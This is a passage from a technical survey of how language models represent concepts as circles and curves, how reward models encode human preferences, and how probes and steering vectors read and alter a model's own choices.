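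The layers after layer 2 can exaggerate small differences. Let t be the position between Wednesday (0) and Thursday (1), and suppose that each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³, which pulls it towards the nearer day. One layer turns 0.3 into 0.22, while three layers turn 0.3 into 0.04 and 0.7 into 0.96. So if we move t steadily from 0 to 1, the result stays near Wednesday at first, then moves quickly towards Thursday and stays near it. The measurements fit this, since the contrast between the days and the gaps between them grew from layer to layer.

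When Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on the arithmetic questions, they changed the token position as well as the layer. They steered early at the day named in the question and late at the position where the model gives its answer. Steering the day in the question worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and not at all by layer 22, presumably because the model had already passed the information on. Steering at the answer position didn't work until layer 18. The comparison may therefore involve two different rings, one for the starting day and one for the answer.

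The experiments support seven points or small regions arranged in a circle more than a continuous ring, which is unsurprising because there are only seven days. Gupta and colleagues point out that concepts with separate values may be especially likely to behave this way, and they did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

### A count that the model rotates

The number of characters in a line of text can take many more values than the day of the week, so it is closer to a continuous quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. If a line already holds 42 of its 50 characters and the next word is "aluminum", the word won't fit, because it needs nine characters including the space before it. The model has to compute this from tokens, without an image of the page.

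When researchers averaged a model's activations for each number of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to hold 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that a concept lies along a single direction. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about the line break. Deleting that part greatly worsened its predictions only where the next token was a newline.

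Keeping 150 counts far enough apart on a line would require an enormous vector for the largest, and giving each count its own direction at right angles to the others would use up too much of the residual stream. A curve avoids both problems, and it also lets the model compare two quantities by rotating the curve of one of them.

Suppose character counts and line widths both lie on a circle, with 2° per character. A width of 50 is at 100° and a count of 45 is at 90°. If an attention head rotates every count by 10°, the count of 45 lines up with the width of 50, and their dot product is at its maximum. The same rotation works for every width, so the head always responds most strongly five characters before the end of the line. If both quantities were single numbers, their product would grow with each of them and have no peak near the boundary.

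Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this. Before the rotation, the vectors for matching counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In one head's own space, the vector for a width had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with the vectors for counts slightly below it. Several heads used different offsets, which together gave a finer estimate of the characters remaining. Later in the model, this estimate and the length of the next word varied along directions nearly at right angles, so a flat boundary could separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to the averages predicted newlines in real text with an AUC of 0.91.

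This is stronger evidence for a curve than the weekday experiments, because the researchers identified the step that uses its shape.

Researchers have also found curved surfaces. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) tested whether seven open models represent positions in the night sky. The researchers put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They then fitted a linear map from the main principal components of the models' activations to positions on a sphere, and tested it on objects they had left out. In six of the models, the map explained 65–85% of the variance at the best layers, with a median error of 12° to 21°. The predicted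 positions are therefore rough, since most constellations have a radius of 10° to 15°.

A flat star chart did not explain the results, because it would have a seam where its left and right edges meet, and the activations showed no sign of one. But the models can state stars' coordinates far more accurately than the spherical map allows, and the sphere was much weaker in prompts about other topics, such as a star's age. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not try to steer the models by moving activations along the sphere, and they leave open what the models use it for.

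### A circle the model doesn't add on

A model that uses a circle to identify a month might not use that circle to do arithmetic. If it did, it could find the month six months after August by adding angles. On a circle with 30° per month, August is at 240°, and adding 180° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or February.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It uses the same addition mechanism for different tasks, whatever the shape of the concept. The mechanism's features repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal addition, whereas adding on the month circle would involve a period of 12.

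This doesn't contradict the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which showed that the model can get the question's starting day or month from a position on the circle. The model could read "August" from the circle, treat it as 8 and do the rest as ordinary addition. The same study found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did very badly on questions such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", where a general ability to add on circles might have helped.

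### Do curves refute directions?

The linear representation hypothesis often combines two claims: that each feature is a single direction, and that an activation is a sum of a few features. The circles count against the first claim but hardly affect the second, because a circular feature can be one of the terms in the sum. Engels and colleagues describe their features as linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions, but more than one.

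Someone who thinks each feature is a single direction can reply that several directions together can produce a curve. Suppose "cold", "mild" and "hot" have directions at right angles to each other. As the temperature rises, their strengths might go from (1, 0, 0) through (0.7, 0.7, 0) to (0, 1, 0), then through (0, 0.7, 0.7) to (0, 0, 1). The activations would follow a curved path even though each feature is a single direction.

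Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make this reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, showing that correlations between the strengths of features are enough to produce a manifold, even if the features' directions are unrelated. They rebuild the manifolds for dates and colour codes from small sets of features. In their broader theory, models build activations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and larger sparse autoencoders should recover more of them.

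They tested the theory on two models that produce embeddings of whole texts. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different data shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. This is good evidence that many features are stable, but it doesn't show that the features along a curve are among them. The proof that the atomic features are unique also assumes that every combination of up to a certain number of them occurs in some input. A text can mention both January and July, but an activation at the word "January" may never combine the two.

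Bhalla and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about stability. Two autoencoders may learn different features for the same curve, because there are many equally good ways to cover it with short pieces. They distinguish several ways an autoencoder could represent a manifold such as a curve, including capturing the whole shape with a few features that are active together at every point, or tiling it with features that each respond to one stretch.

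In Llama 3.1 8B, five types of autoencoder did something in between, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They needed many more features than the manifold had dimensions, and those features overlapped and partly repeated each other. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active at every tenth year. We would learn little about the curve from one such feature, and steering with it could push the activation off the curve.

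To find which features belong to the same manifold, the researchers modelled which ones tend to be active together:

p(s) ∝ exp(sum over pairs of J_ij s_i s_j + sum over features of h_i s_i)

Here s_i is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and h_i accounts for how often it is active overall. J_ij is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features that tile a curve often exclude each other, so a large positive or negative J_ij can mean they belong together. Grouping features by J_ij separated those for colours, days and temperatures much better than using the cosine between their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done.

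In the line-breaking study, the feature and curve descriptions agreed closely. Ten features covered the range of character counts, usually with two active at a time, and they reproduced the curve closely apart from slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues used these features to find the mechanism. But describing how the model compares the count with the line width would require listing many interactions between count features and width features, whereas on the curve the comparison is a single rotation.

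## Can human preferences be modelled as points or directions?

Developers train language models partly on human choices. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their picks by giving every response a score. The usual design represents each response as a point and the preference as a direction. An older model from psychology represents the person as a point as well.

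### Scoring a response along a direction

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last step. It reads a prompt x and a response y and computes an activation φ(x, y). A vector w, the reward head, turns the activation into a score:

r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y)

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people choose y₁ over y₂:

p(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

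Suppose w is (1, 2) and the two responses have the activations (3, 1) and (2, 1). Their scores are 5 and 4, so people should prefer the first 73% of the time. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that the difference in scores equals w·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)). Training the reward head therefore means finding a direction along which chosen responses tend to lie further than rejected ones. This is like fitting a linear probe to the differences between activations, except that developers often train the rest of the network too, which moves the points as well as the direction.

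Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the data determine the scores only up to an added constant, because only differences between scores affect the probabilities. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a poem that scores 5 for one prompt isn't necessarily better than a recipe that scores 3 for another.

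In this model, the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C also determine the probability that A beats C. If the first two are 70%, the third must be 84%, because the log odds add. The model also cannot represent a response having too much of a quality, since moving a response further along w always raises its score.

### Giving the person a position

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model in which people can have too much of a good thing. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply it to AI systems. Each person has an ideal point a in the same space as the responses, and prefers whichever response is closer to it. The probability of choosing x₁ over x₂ rises with the difference between the squared distances, which we can expand:

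|x₂ − a|² − |x₁ − a|² = 2a·(x₁ − x₂) + |x₂|² − |x₁|²

The first term on the right is a Bradley–Terry difference with 2a as the reward head. The other two terms make the ideal point model different, but they cancel if the responses' vectors all have the same length. The person's ideal point then acts as a direction.

The two models also agree when the ideal point is very far away. Write a as tu, where u is a vector of length 1 and t is the distance from the origin. Dividing the difference by 2t doesn't change which response is closer, and it leaves

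u·(x₁ − x₂) + (|x₂|² − |x₁|²) / 2t

As t grows, the second term shrinks towards zero. Someone who wants responses far more accurate than any available will therefore choose as though accuracy were a direction.

Point and direction models can rank responses differently when a user's ideal lies within the range of the available responses. Suppose three replies are 1, 3 and 5 sentences long, and the user likes 3 sentences best. An ideal point at 3 gives squared distances of 4, 0 and 4, so the point model ranks the 3-sentence reply first. A direction on the same axis, with weight w on length, gives scores of w, 3w and 5w, so the 3-sentence reply can't score higher than both of the others for any value of w.

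But a direction can describe this user if we add a second coordinate, the square of the length. The replies are then at (1, 1), (3, 9) and (5, 25), and the reward head (6, −1) gives them scores of 5, 9 and 5. This works for any ideal point, because

−|x − a|² = 2a·x − |x|² − |a|²

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the activation includes |x|² as an extra coordinate, a reward head with weights (2a, −1) reproduces the ideal point model exactly.

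Whether a preference is a point or a direction depends on the space we use to describe the responses. A large network can learn features such as "close to three sentences", so a reward head may predict choices well only because training has placed the better responses further along w. Its accuracy doesn't show that people always want more of some quality.

### Users as mixtures of typical users

An ideal point for each person would take a lot of data to learn, and what we learned about one person wouldn't help with the next. PAL therefore assumes that everyone's ideal point is a blend of a few shared prototypes:

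a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With prototypes at 1 and 5 sentences, a user with equal weights has an ideal length of 3 sentences. Once the system has learned the prototypes, it only has to learn a new user's weights, which takes far fewer comparisons. But a user's ideal can't lie outside the range of the prototypes, so these two can't describe someone who wants 7 sentences.

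Chen and colleagues train a small network to map a language model's responses into a space where distance predicts people's choices, rather than assuming that ordinary distance in the model's own space matches human judgement. In a second version of PAL, the ideal depends on the prompt, and the angle between vectors replaces the distance. That version gives all the response vectors the same length, so by the algebra above it is a direction model, with a direction that varies with the user and the prompt.

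PAL did well on data designed to include disagreement between users. In one test, the researchers added colour filters to pairs of images and created two groups of users with opposite tastes in filters. At the strongest setting, PAL correctly predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with one preference shared by all users.

On real choices between summaries of Reddit posts, the extra prototypes made almost no difference. For users in the training data, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. For new users, it was 59.2%, 59.5% and 59.2%.

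This doesn't show that people have the same taste in summaries, because the company that collected the data gave its workers strict criteria and kept those who agreed with its researchers. PAL also used an image dataset with little disagreement. Where several users had judged the same pair of images in its training set, they disagreed on only 701 of 12,487 pairs, so a model of disagreement can't gain much from data like these.

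### Many directions instead of one

Luo and colleagues keep the direction model but use many directions. They took 550,000 comparisons, subtracted the activation of each rejected response from that of the chosen one, and ran principal component analysis on the differences. They used each component as a reward head and modelled a person's preference as a weighted sum of the heads.

The components are the directions in which chosen and rejected responses differ most, but chosen responses don't necessarily score higher along them. Luo and colleagues give an approximate derivation that connects the components to Bradley–Terry training, but it is flawed because it first shifts the differences so that their average is zero. After that shift, chosen responses no longer score higher on average in any direction, and the reward head that best fits the data is w = 0. Support for the method therefore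 has to come from its results.

Single components gave the most striking results. With one small reward model, an ordinary trained head correctly predicted 50.6% of choices about user-friendliness and 69.0% of choices about humour, while the best components reached 79.8% and 96.4%. But the researchers picked the best of 100 components separately for each attribute, using the same comparisons on which they report its score. Each attribute had a little over 80 comparisons. With 85, the best of 100 heads performing at chance should get about 64% right. Luck can't explain a score of 96.4%, but this selection inflates all of the best components' scores.

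In a fairer experiment, the researchers gave the method five comparisons for each of five attributes. It put more weight on the components that predicted those comparisons well, then predicted other choices. The researchers did the same with 100 random directions. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Reward heads | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head, no adaptation | 71.4% | 84.4% |
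| Random directions, uniform entries | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Random directions, bell-curve entries | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The principal components did best in both models. In the smaller model, though, random directions achieved up to about 70% of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from having many directions and a few examples for choosing among them. The "users" in this experiment were criteria such as humour or scientific rigour, and real people may be less consistent.

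Luo and colleagues also suggest comparing preferences by the distance between their vectors. But as with unembedding vectors, a change of coordinates can alter these distances without changing any score.

### Preferences that form a cycle

For any one person, both models give each response a single number, either a score or a squared distance, so neither can describe someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. People might choose this way if different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, A might be noticeably more accurate than B, B clearer than C, and C shorter than A.

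The General Preference Model can represent such cycles. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. In its simplest form, each response is a vector of length 1 in a plane. The score of a = (a₁, a₂) against b = (b₁, b₂) is

s(a, b) = a₂b₁ − a₁b₂

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score s, a property known as skew symmetry. The probability that response a is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^−λs), where λ depends on the prompt.

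If three responses are 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, −0.87) and C at (−0.5, 0.87), then A scores 0.87 against B, as does B against C and C against A. If λ is 1, each of these scores means a 70% chance of winning. A Bradley–Terry model trained equally on all three pairs would give the responses the same score and predict a 50% chance for every pair.

Each response is still a point here, but the direction in which it improves depends on what we compare it with. This is because the score equals the dot product of a with (−b₂, b₁), which is b rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise.

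The full model adds the scores from several planes. Umer and colleagues used three planes, which they say roughly separated helpfulness from verbosity, factual accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness.

A single plane can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. If A, B and C form a cycle, they must be spread all the way round the circle. To beat all three, a fourth response D would have to lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from each of them, which would put A, B and C in the same half of the circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that adding planes doesn't fully solve this, because for any fixed number of planes there is a cycle for which they can't represent a response that beats all its members.

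Their solution is to add the two kinds of score together:

s = (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) + cyclic score

If the cyclic score always lies between −1 and 1, giving D an ordinary score 2 points above the others guarantees that D beats them and leaves the cycle among them intact.

There is little evidence that modelling real preferences requires any of this. Huang and colleagues showed that their combined model learns cycles with an overall winner faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model, but they constructed those cycles themselves from ratings on several criteria. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the combined model scored 57.6% with a small language model, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the General Preference Model. With a larger language model, it scored 71.0%, against 70.1% for both of the others. Most of the test involves picking the one good response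 out of four, so we can't infer from these small gains whether anyone's preferences are cyclic.

Results from training chatbots are also hard to interpret. Umer and colleagues trained one with their own method and the General Preference Model. Another language model, acting as judge, chose its responses over GPT-4 Turbo's 56.5% of the time after a correction for length. A chatbot trained with a different but comparable method and a Bradley–Terry reward model reached 41.9%.

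But their method also rescales each plane's score and intervenes when one plane starts to dominate training. Swapping Bradley–Terry for the General Preference Model lowered the length-corrected win rate in each of four comparisons that kept an existing training method fixed. Uncorrected win rates rose, but so did the length of the responses. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the new training method than from the ability to represent cycles.

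### Indifference or disagreement?

Preference data pooled from several people can contain a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person could still have an ideal point. If the responses are the corners of a triangle, each person's ideal point lies near their first choice, shifted a little towards their second.

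Pooling choices can also hide a preference. With the earlier replies of 1, 3 and 5 sentences, users whose ideal is 1 always pick the shorter reply, and users whose ideal is 5 always pick the longer one. If half of all users are in each group, every comparison splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared about length. A Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same score in both cases, even though every user in the first case has a strong preference.

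Pukdee and colleagues show that a set of comparisons, each with a prompt, a winner and a loser, contains no information about preferences beyond the probability that one response beats another. If two populations have the same probabilities, no model trained on these comparisons can distinguish them, even with more data of the same kind.

Rankings can distinguish divided users from indifferent ones. The divided users would produce only the orders 1, 3, 5 and 5, 3, 1, while indifferent users would produce all six possible orders. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that identifying the mix of annotator types requires rankings of three or more responses, rather than comparisons between two. In this example, several comparisons known to come from the same user would also work, because a user who always picks the shorter reply is not indifferent.

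Even a good fit to the Bradley–Terry model can mislead. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the model fits automatically if, for each prompt, the winners and losers come from two independent sources. The score is then

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y) / p₋(y)]

Here p₊ is the probability that the source of winners produces the response y, and p₋ is the probability that the source of losers produces it. A developer might take the winners from a strong model and the losers from a weak one. The reward model would then learn to tell the two models apart, so its excellent fit would not be evidence about what people want.

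If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, training finds the closest approximation to the true probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. In the cycle above, collecting many more comparisons of A and B would push A's score above B's. The direction a reward model learns therefore depends partly on which pairs people were asked to compare.

### How far do tastes differ?

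*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where users choose between responses from two anonymous models, to estimate how users' preferences differ. It describes each user by the weight they give to 13 features such as length, tables and emoji, to accuracy as judged by another language model, and to a few attributes of the model that wrote the response. Each user is a direction in a space where each axis is one of these named properties.

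Other things being equal, the average user picks a response with a table 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer responses without one. Emoji are about as divisive, with 46% of users against them. Length is less divisive, with the average user picking a response one standard deviation longer 60% of the time and only 9% of users preferring shorter ones.

These differences are large enough to affect which model suits a user. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of ten models for the average user, but a different model was best for 53% of simulated users. Choosing among the ten models' responses based on the prompt alone beat always using Gemini 2.5 Pro 54% of the time, and also considering the user's tastes raised this to 65%. However, these win rates come from the same statistical model that estimated the tastes, and no one voted on the chosen responses.

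Estimates of how much tastes vary also depend on assumptions. If 54% of votes go to responses with tables, everyone may like tables slightly, or 54% of people may insist on them. Fradkin and colleagues distinguish such cases by comparing votes, including votes that both responses were bad, across many kinds of pairs, and by assuming that tastes for style follow a bell curve. They didn't link votes by the same user, so they can't tell a lasting taste for tables from a passing one.

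Their model has no ideal points either. Someone who likes medium-length responses would choose the longer of two short ones and the shorter of two long ones. A model that only allows directions could misrepresent this as a difference between users or a change of mind.

The PRISM dataset records who gave each rating, so we can separate differences between people from differences between occasions. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people, typically over six conversations each. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17, both measured relative to how widely each person's ratings varied. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, which matches the estimate from Arena. For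 most features, however, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

Six conversations were too few to estimate a person's direction. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations in which people did differ gave correlations almost as low, so the low correlation was due more to a lack of data than to a lack of differences between people. A model with the same weights for everyone put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average person raised it by 1.11 points.

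People's stated preferences predicted how much weight they gave to measured features of the text only when those preferences were specific. Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of broad qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. On average, these ratings didn't predict the weight they gave to features meant to capture those qualities. But people who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in others. People who considered a quality important also gave higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. Stated priorities may therefore correspond to directions in a space of perceived qualities, which simple measurements of the text don't capture well.

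Fradkin and colleagues are more optimistic about learning a user's tastes. In their simulations, 40 comparisons closed 58% of the gap between knowing only the prompt and knowing the user's tastes exactly. But the simulated users had fixed tastes that followed the model's own equations. In PRISM, real users' tastes changed between conversations, so 40 comparisons would probably close less of the gap for them.

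## Are preferences already present in a model's activations?

Developers often train a whole network as a reward model, but an ordinary language model may already contain information about which responses people prefer. Separately, the model may itself tend to choose some things over others. For example, it could represent which of two jokes people find funnier without being more likely to tell that one, or it could consistently pick coding tasks over poems regardless of what people like. Researchers study information about people's preferences by comparing activations with people's choices, and they study the model's own preferences by comparing activations with the model's choices.

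### Reading people's choices

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token, and HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people picked the better of two replies in a conversation. Kirin left the model unchanged, averaged its activations over the end of each conversation, and trained a linear probe on the difference between the chosen and rejected versions. On 8,000 held-out pairs, the probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network reached 64.9%. A classifier that used only the lengths of the replies and of the activation vectors got 52.9%. The activations therefore contain some information about people's preferences beyond these lengths, but a linear probe can't extract much of it.

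Kirin earlier reported accuracies of 84.5% for a linear probe and 95.2% for a more complex evaluator, but withdrew both figures in November 2026. The evaluator's test had always put the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first. In a rerun, its accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Averaging the evaluator's scores from both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%. The probe had done well because its test examples came from the same pairs as its training examples.

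Kirin also withdrew the evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each one. A linear probe can't distinguish these two possibilities because, like a reward head, it subtracts one reply's score from the other's. A nonlinear network that processed both replies together beat one that scored them separately by 0.7 percentage points, which is too little to show which possibility is correct.

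Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found similar accuracy on HH-RLHF (57–62%) in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The preference information was present even in models that had only been pretrained. They suggest that their probes are close to the best possible accuracy, because human annotators agree only about 63% of the time.

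The limit could be higher than 63%. Suppose that for every pair, 75.5% of people prefer the same reply. Two random people then agree 63% of the time (0.755² + 0.245²), but a probe that always picks the majority's choice matches a random person 75.5% of the time. The limit would be 63% only if people agreed completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and trained a language model on the result. Another language model judged this model's responses to be better than those of a model trained directly on the 500 pairs. That judge is a weakness, because a Qwen model of the same size matched people's choices only 47.2% of the time on HH-RLHF, the dataset used for the comparison. When asked which reply was better, the smallest Qwen model did no better than chance (49.6%), but a probe on its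 activations got 57.7%. So a model's activations may contain information about people's preferences that the model doesn't use when asked about them.

Training a model on preferences doesn't always make them easier to read from its activations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on three models. Two methods, KTO and GRPO, made preferences easier for a linear probe to read, while DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in two of the models. ORPO also made those two models' responses much worse, but DPO left their average quality about the same. We therefore can't use how easily a probe reads preferences to judge how well a model satisfies them.

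Galatolo and Beloucif found that the effect may also depend on whose preferences we test. After standard preference training, the centroids for chosen and rejected responses moved further apart on common datasets. On PRISM, whose participants come from many countries, they moved closer together or merged. Standard training may therefore make a model worse at recognising less common preferences, though a probe can still separate responses whose centroids have merged.

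Models can also give inconsistent answers when asked to quantify someone's preferences. If a model estimates that a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single set of values could reproduce models' answers to such questions.

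### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues measured which outcomes language models themselves tend to choose. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", then showed 23 models two at a time, in both orders, and asked each model which it preferred. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more the model favours it.

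Their method, a Thurstonian model, is a close relative of Bradley–Terry. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the parrot has a mean of 1 and a kayak has a mean of 0, the model picks the parrot 84% of the time when both have σ² = 0.5, and 69% of the time when both have σ² = 2.

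The fit was better for larger models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Linear probes could predict the utilities from activations, and they were more accurate in larger models.

However, the utilities depend on what the model is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put similar choices inside tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. Utilities measured in one context may therefore not apply in others.

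### One ordering or several?

Fitting one utility to each outcome assumes that the model has a single ordering and that any inconsistency is noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models repeatedly chose which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

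If a model's choices come from one ordering with the same noise for every item, they should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every case, the models violated this condition more than such noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed.

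The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues can explain some of these violations, because it allows a different amount of noise for each outcome. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The model then chooses A over B 84% of the time, B over C 63% of the time, and A over C only 75% of the time, even though the means give a single ordering. But no such model can produce a cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found one in GPT-OSS 20B. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

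Pooling several people's consistent rankings can produce a cycle, and pooling several orderings within one model can too. Chawla and colleagues therefore assumed that each choice uses ordering k with probability π_k:

p(i over j) = sum over k of π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk))]

θ_ik is the score of item i in ordering k, and α_k is the chance of picking at random. This model generally predicted choices between held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The number of orderings needed varied a lot; for the car dilemmas, it was one for Gemma 4 31B, about five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and two or three for people.

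The factual questions also produced several orderings, so each ordering doesn't necessarily represent a separate set of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. This kind of inconsistency doesn't require a conflict of values, and some of the inconsistency in moral choices may have similar causes.

### The preference vector

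Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction behind a model's own choices. They wanted an evaluative representation, one that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A descriptive representation of ice cream might encode that it is cold, while an evaluative one would encode that it is good. They required the representation to predict the model's preferences, to change when those preferences change, and to alter the model's choices when it is changed.

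The researchers gathered 6,000 tasks, including ordinary requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, had each model choose which to complete, and fitted a utility to each task from these choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation near the end of the user's message, and called the probe's direction the preference vector. On held-out tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

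A probe could predict the utilities by detecting the topic or wording of a task. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on embeddings from a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text is about. That probe predicted the utilities less well, especially for new topics.

To test the second condition, they kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences with a prompt. After the prompt "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the change in the probe's score for tasks about cheese correlated closely with the change in the model's choices (r ≈ 0.95). In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to add or remove an interest. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the interest changed most in score in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

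They also told the models to play an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They wrote replies that carried out 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless versions of those requests, then compared the probe's scores at the end of each reply. The table shows the average score for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones in Gemma.

| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
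| Text-encoder baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With the evil persona, the preference vector scored harmful replies higher, while the baseline still scored them lower. But the baseline also moved towards zero, so the wording of the conversation may explain part of the change. The sign flipped clearly only in Gemma at the end of the reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the difference shrank without changing sign.

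### Steering the model's choice

For the third condition, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. In Gemma, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 at the most negative setting to about 0.99 at the most positive. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering only one task produced about half the change.

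This shows that the vector is enough to control the choice, but the choice rarely depends on it. When the researchers removed the vector's direction from every activation at a layer, Gemma made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. This is consistent with Jiang's argument that erasing one direction usually leaves the information available elsewhere. Probes trained after the removal could still predict utilities, but they no longer worked well on new topics.

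Steering failed in Qwen, even though its utilities were easier to read than Gemma's. Steering changed the probability of a choice by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma at the same strength. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, and the vector may have been the wrong one to steer with. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best direction for reading a concept differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering directions were closer to the difference of means, so a difference-of-means vector might work better in Qwen.

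### Do personas share the vector?

Gilg and colleagues used prompts to create six personas in Gemma, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. They tested whether a probe trained on the default assistant's choices could predict each persona's choices. If the probe only detected what the assistant would like, it should do no better than the assistant's own utilities, but it did better for all six personas. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's utilities and at +0.24 with the probe's predictions.

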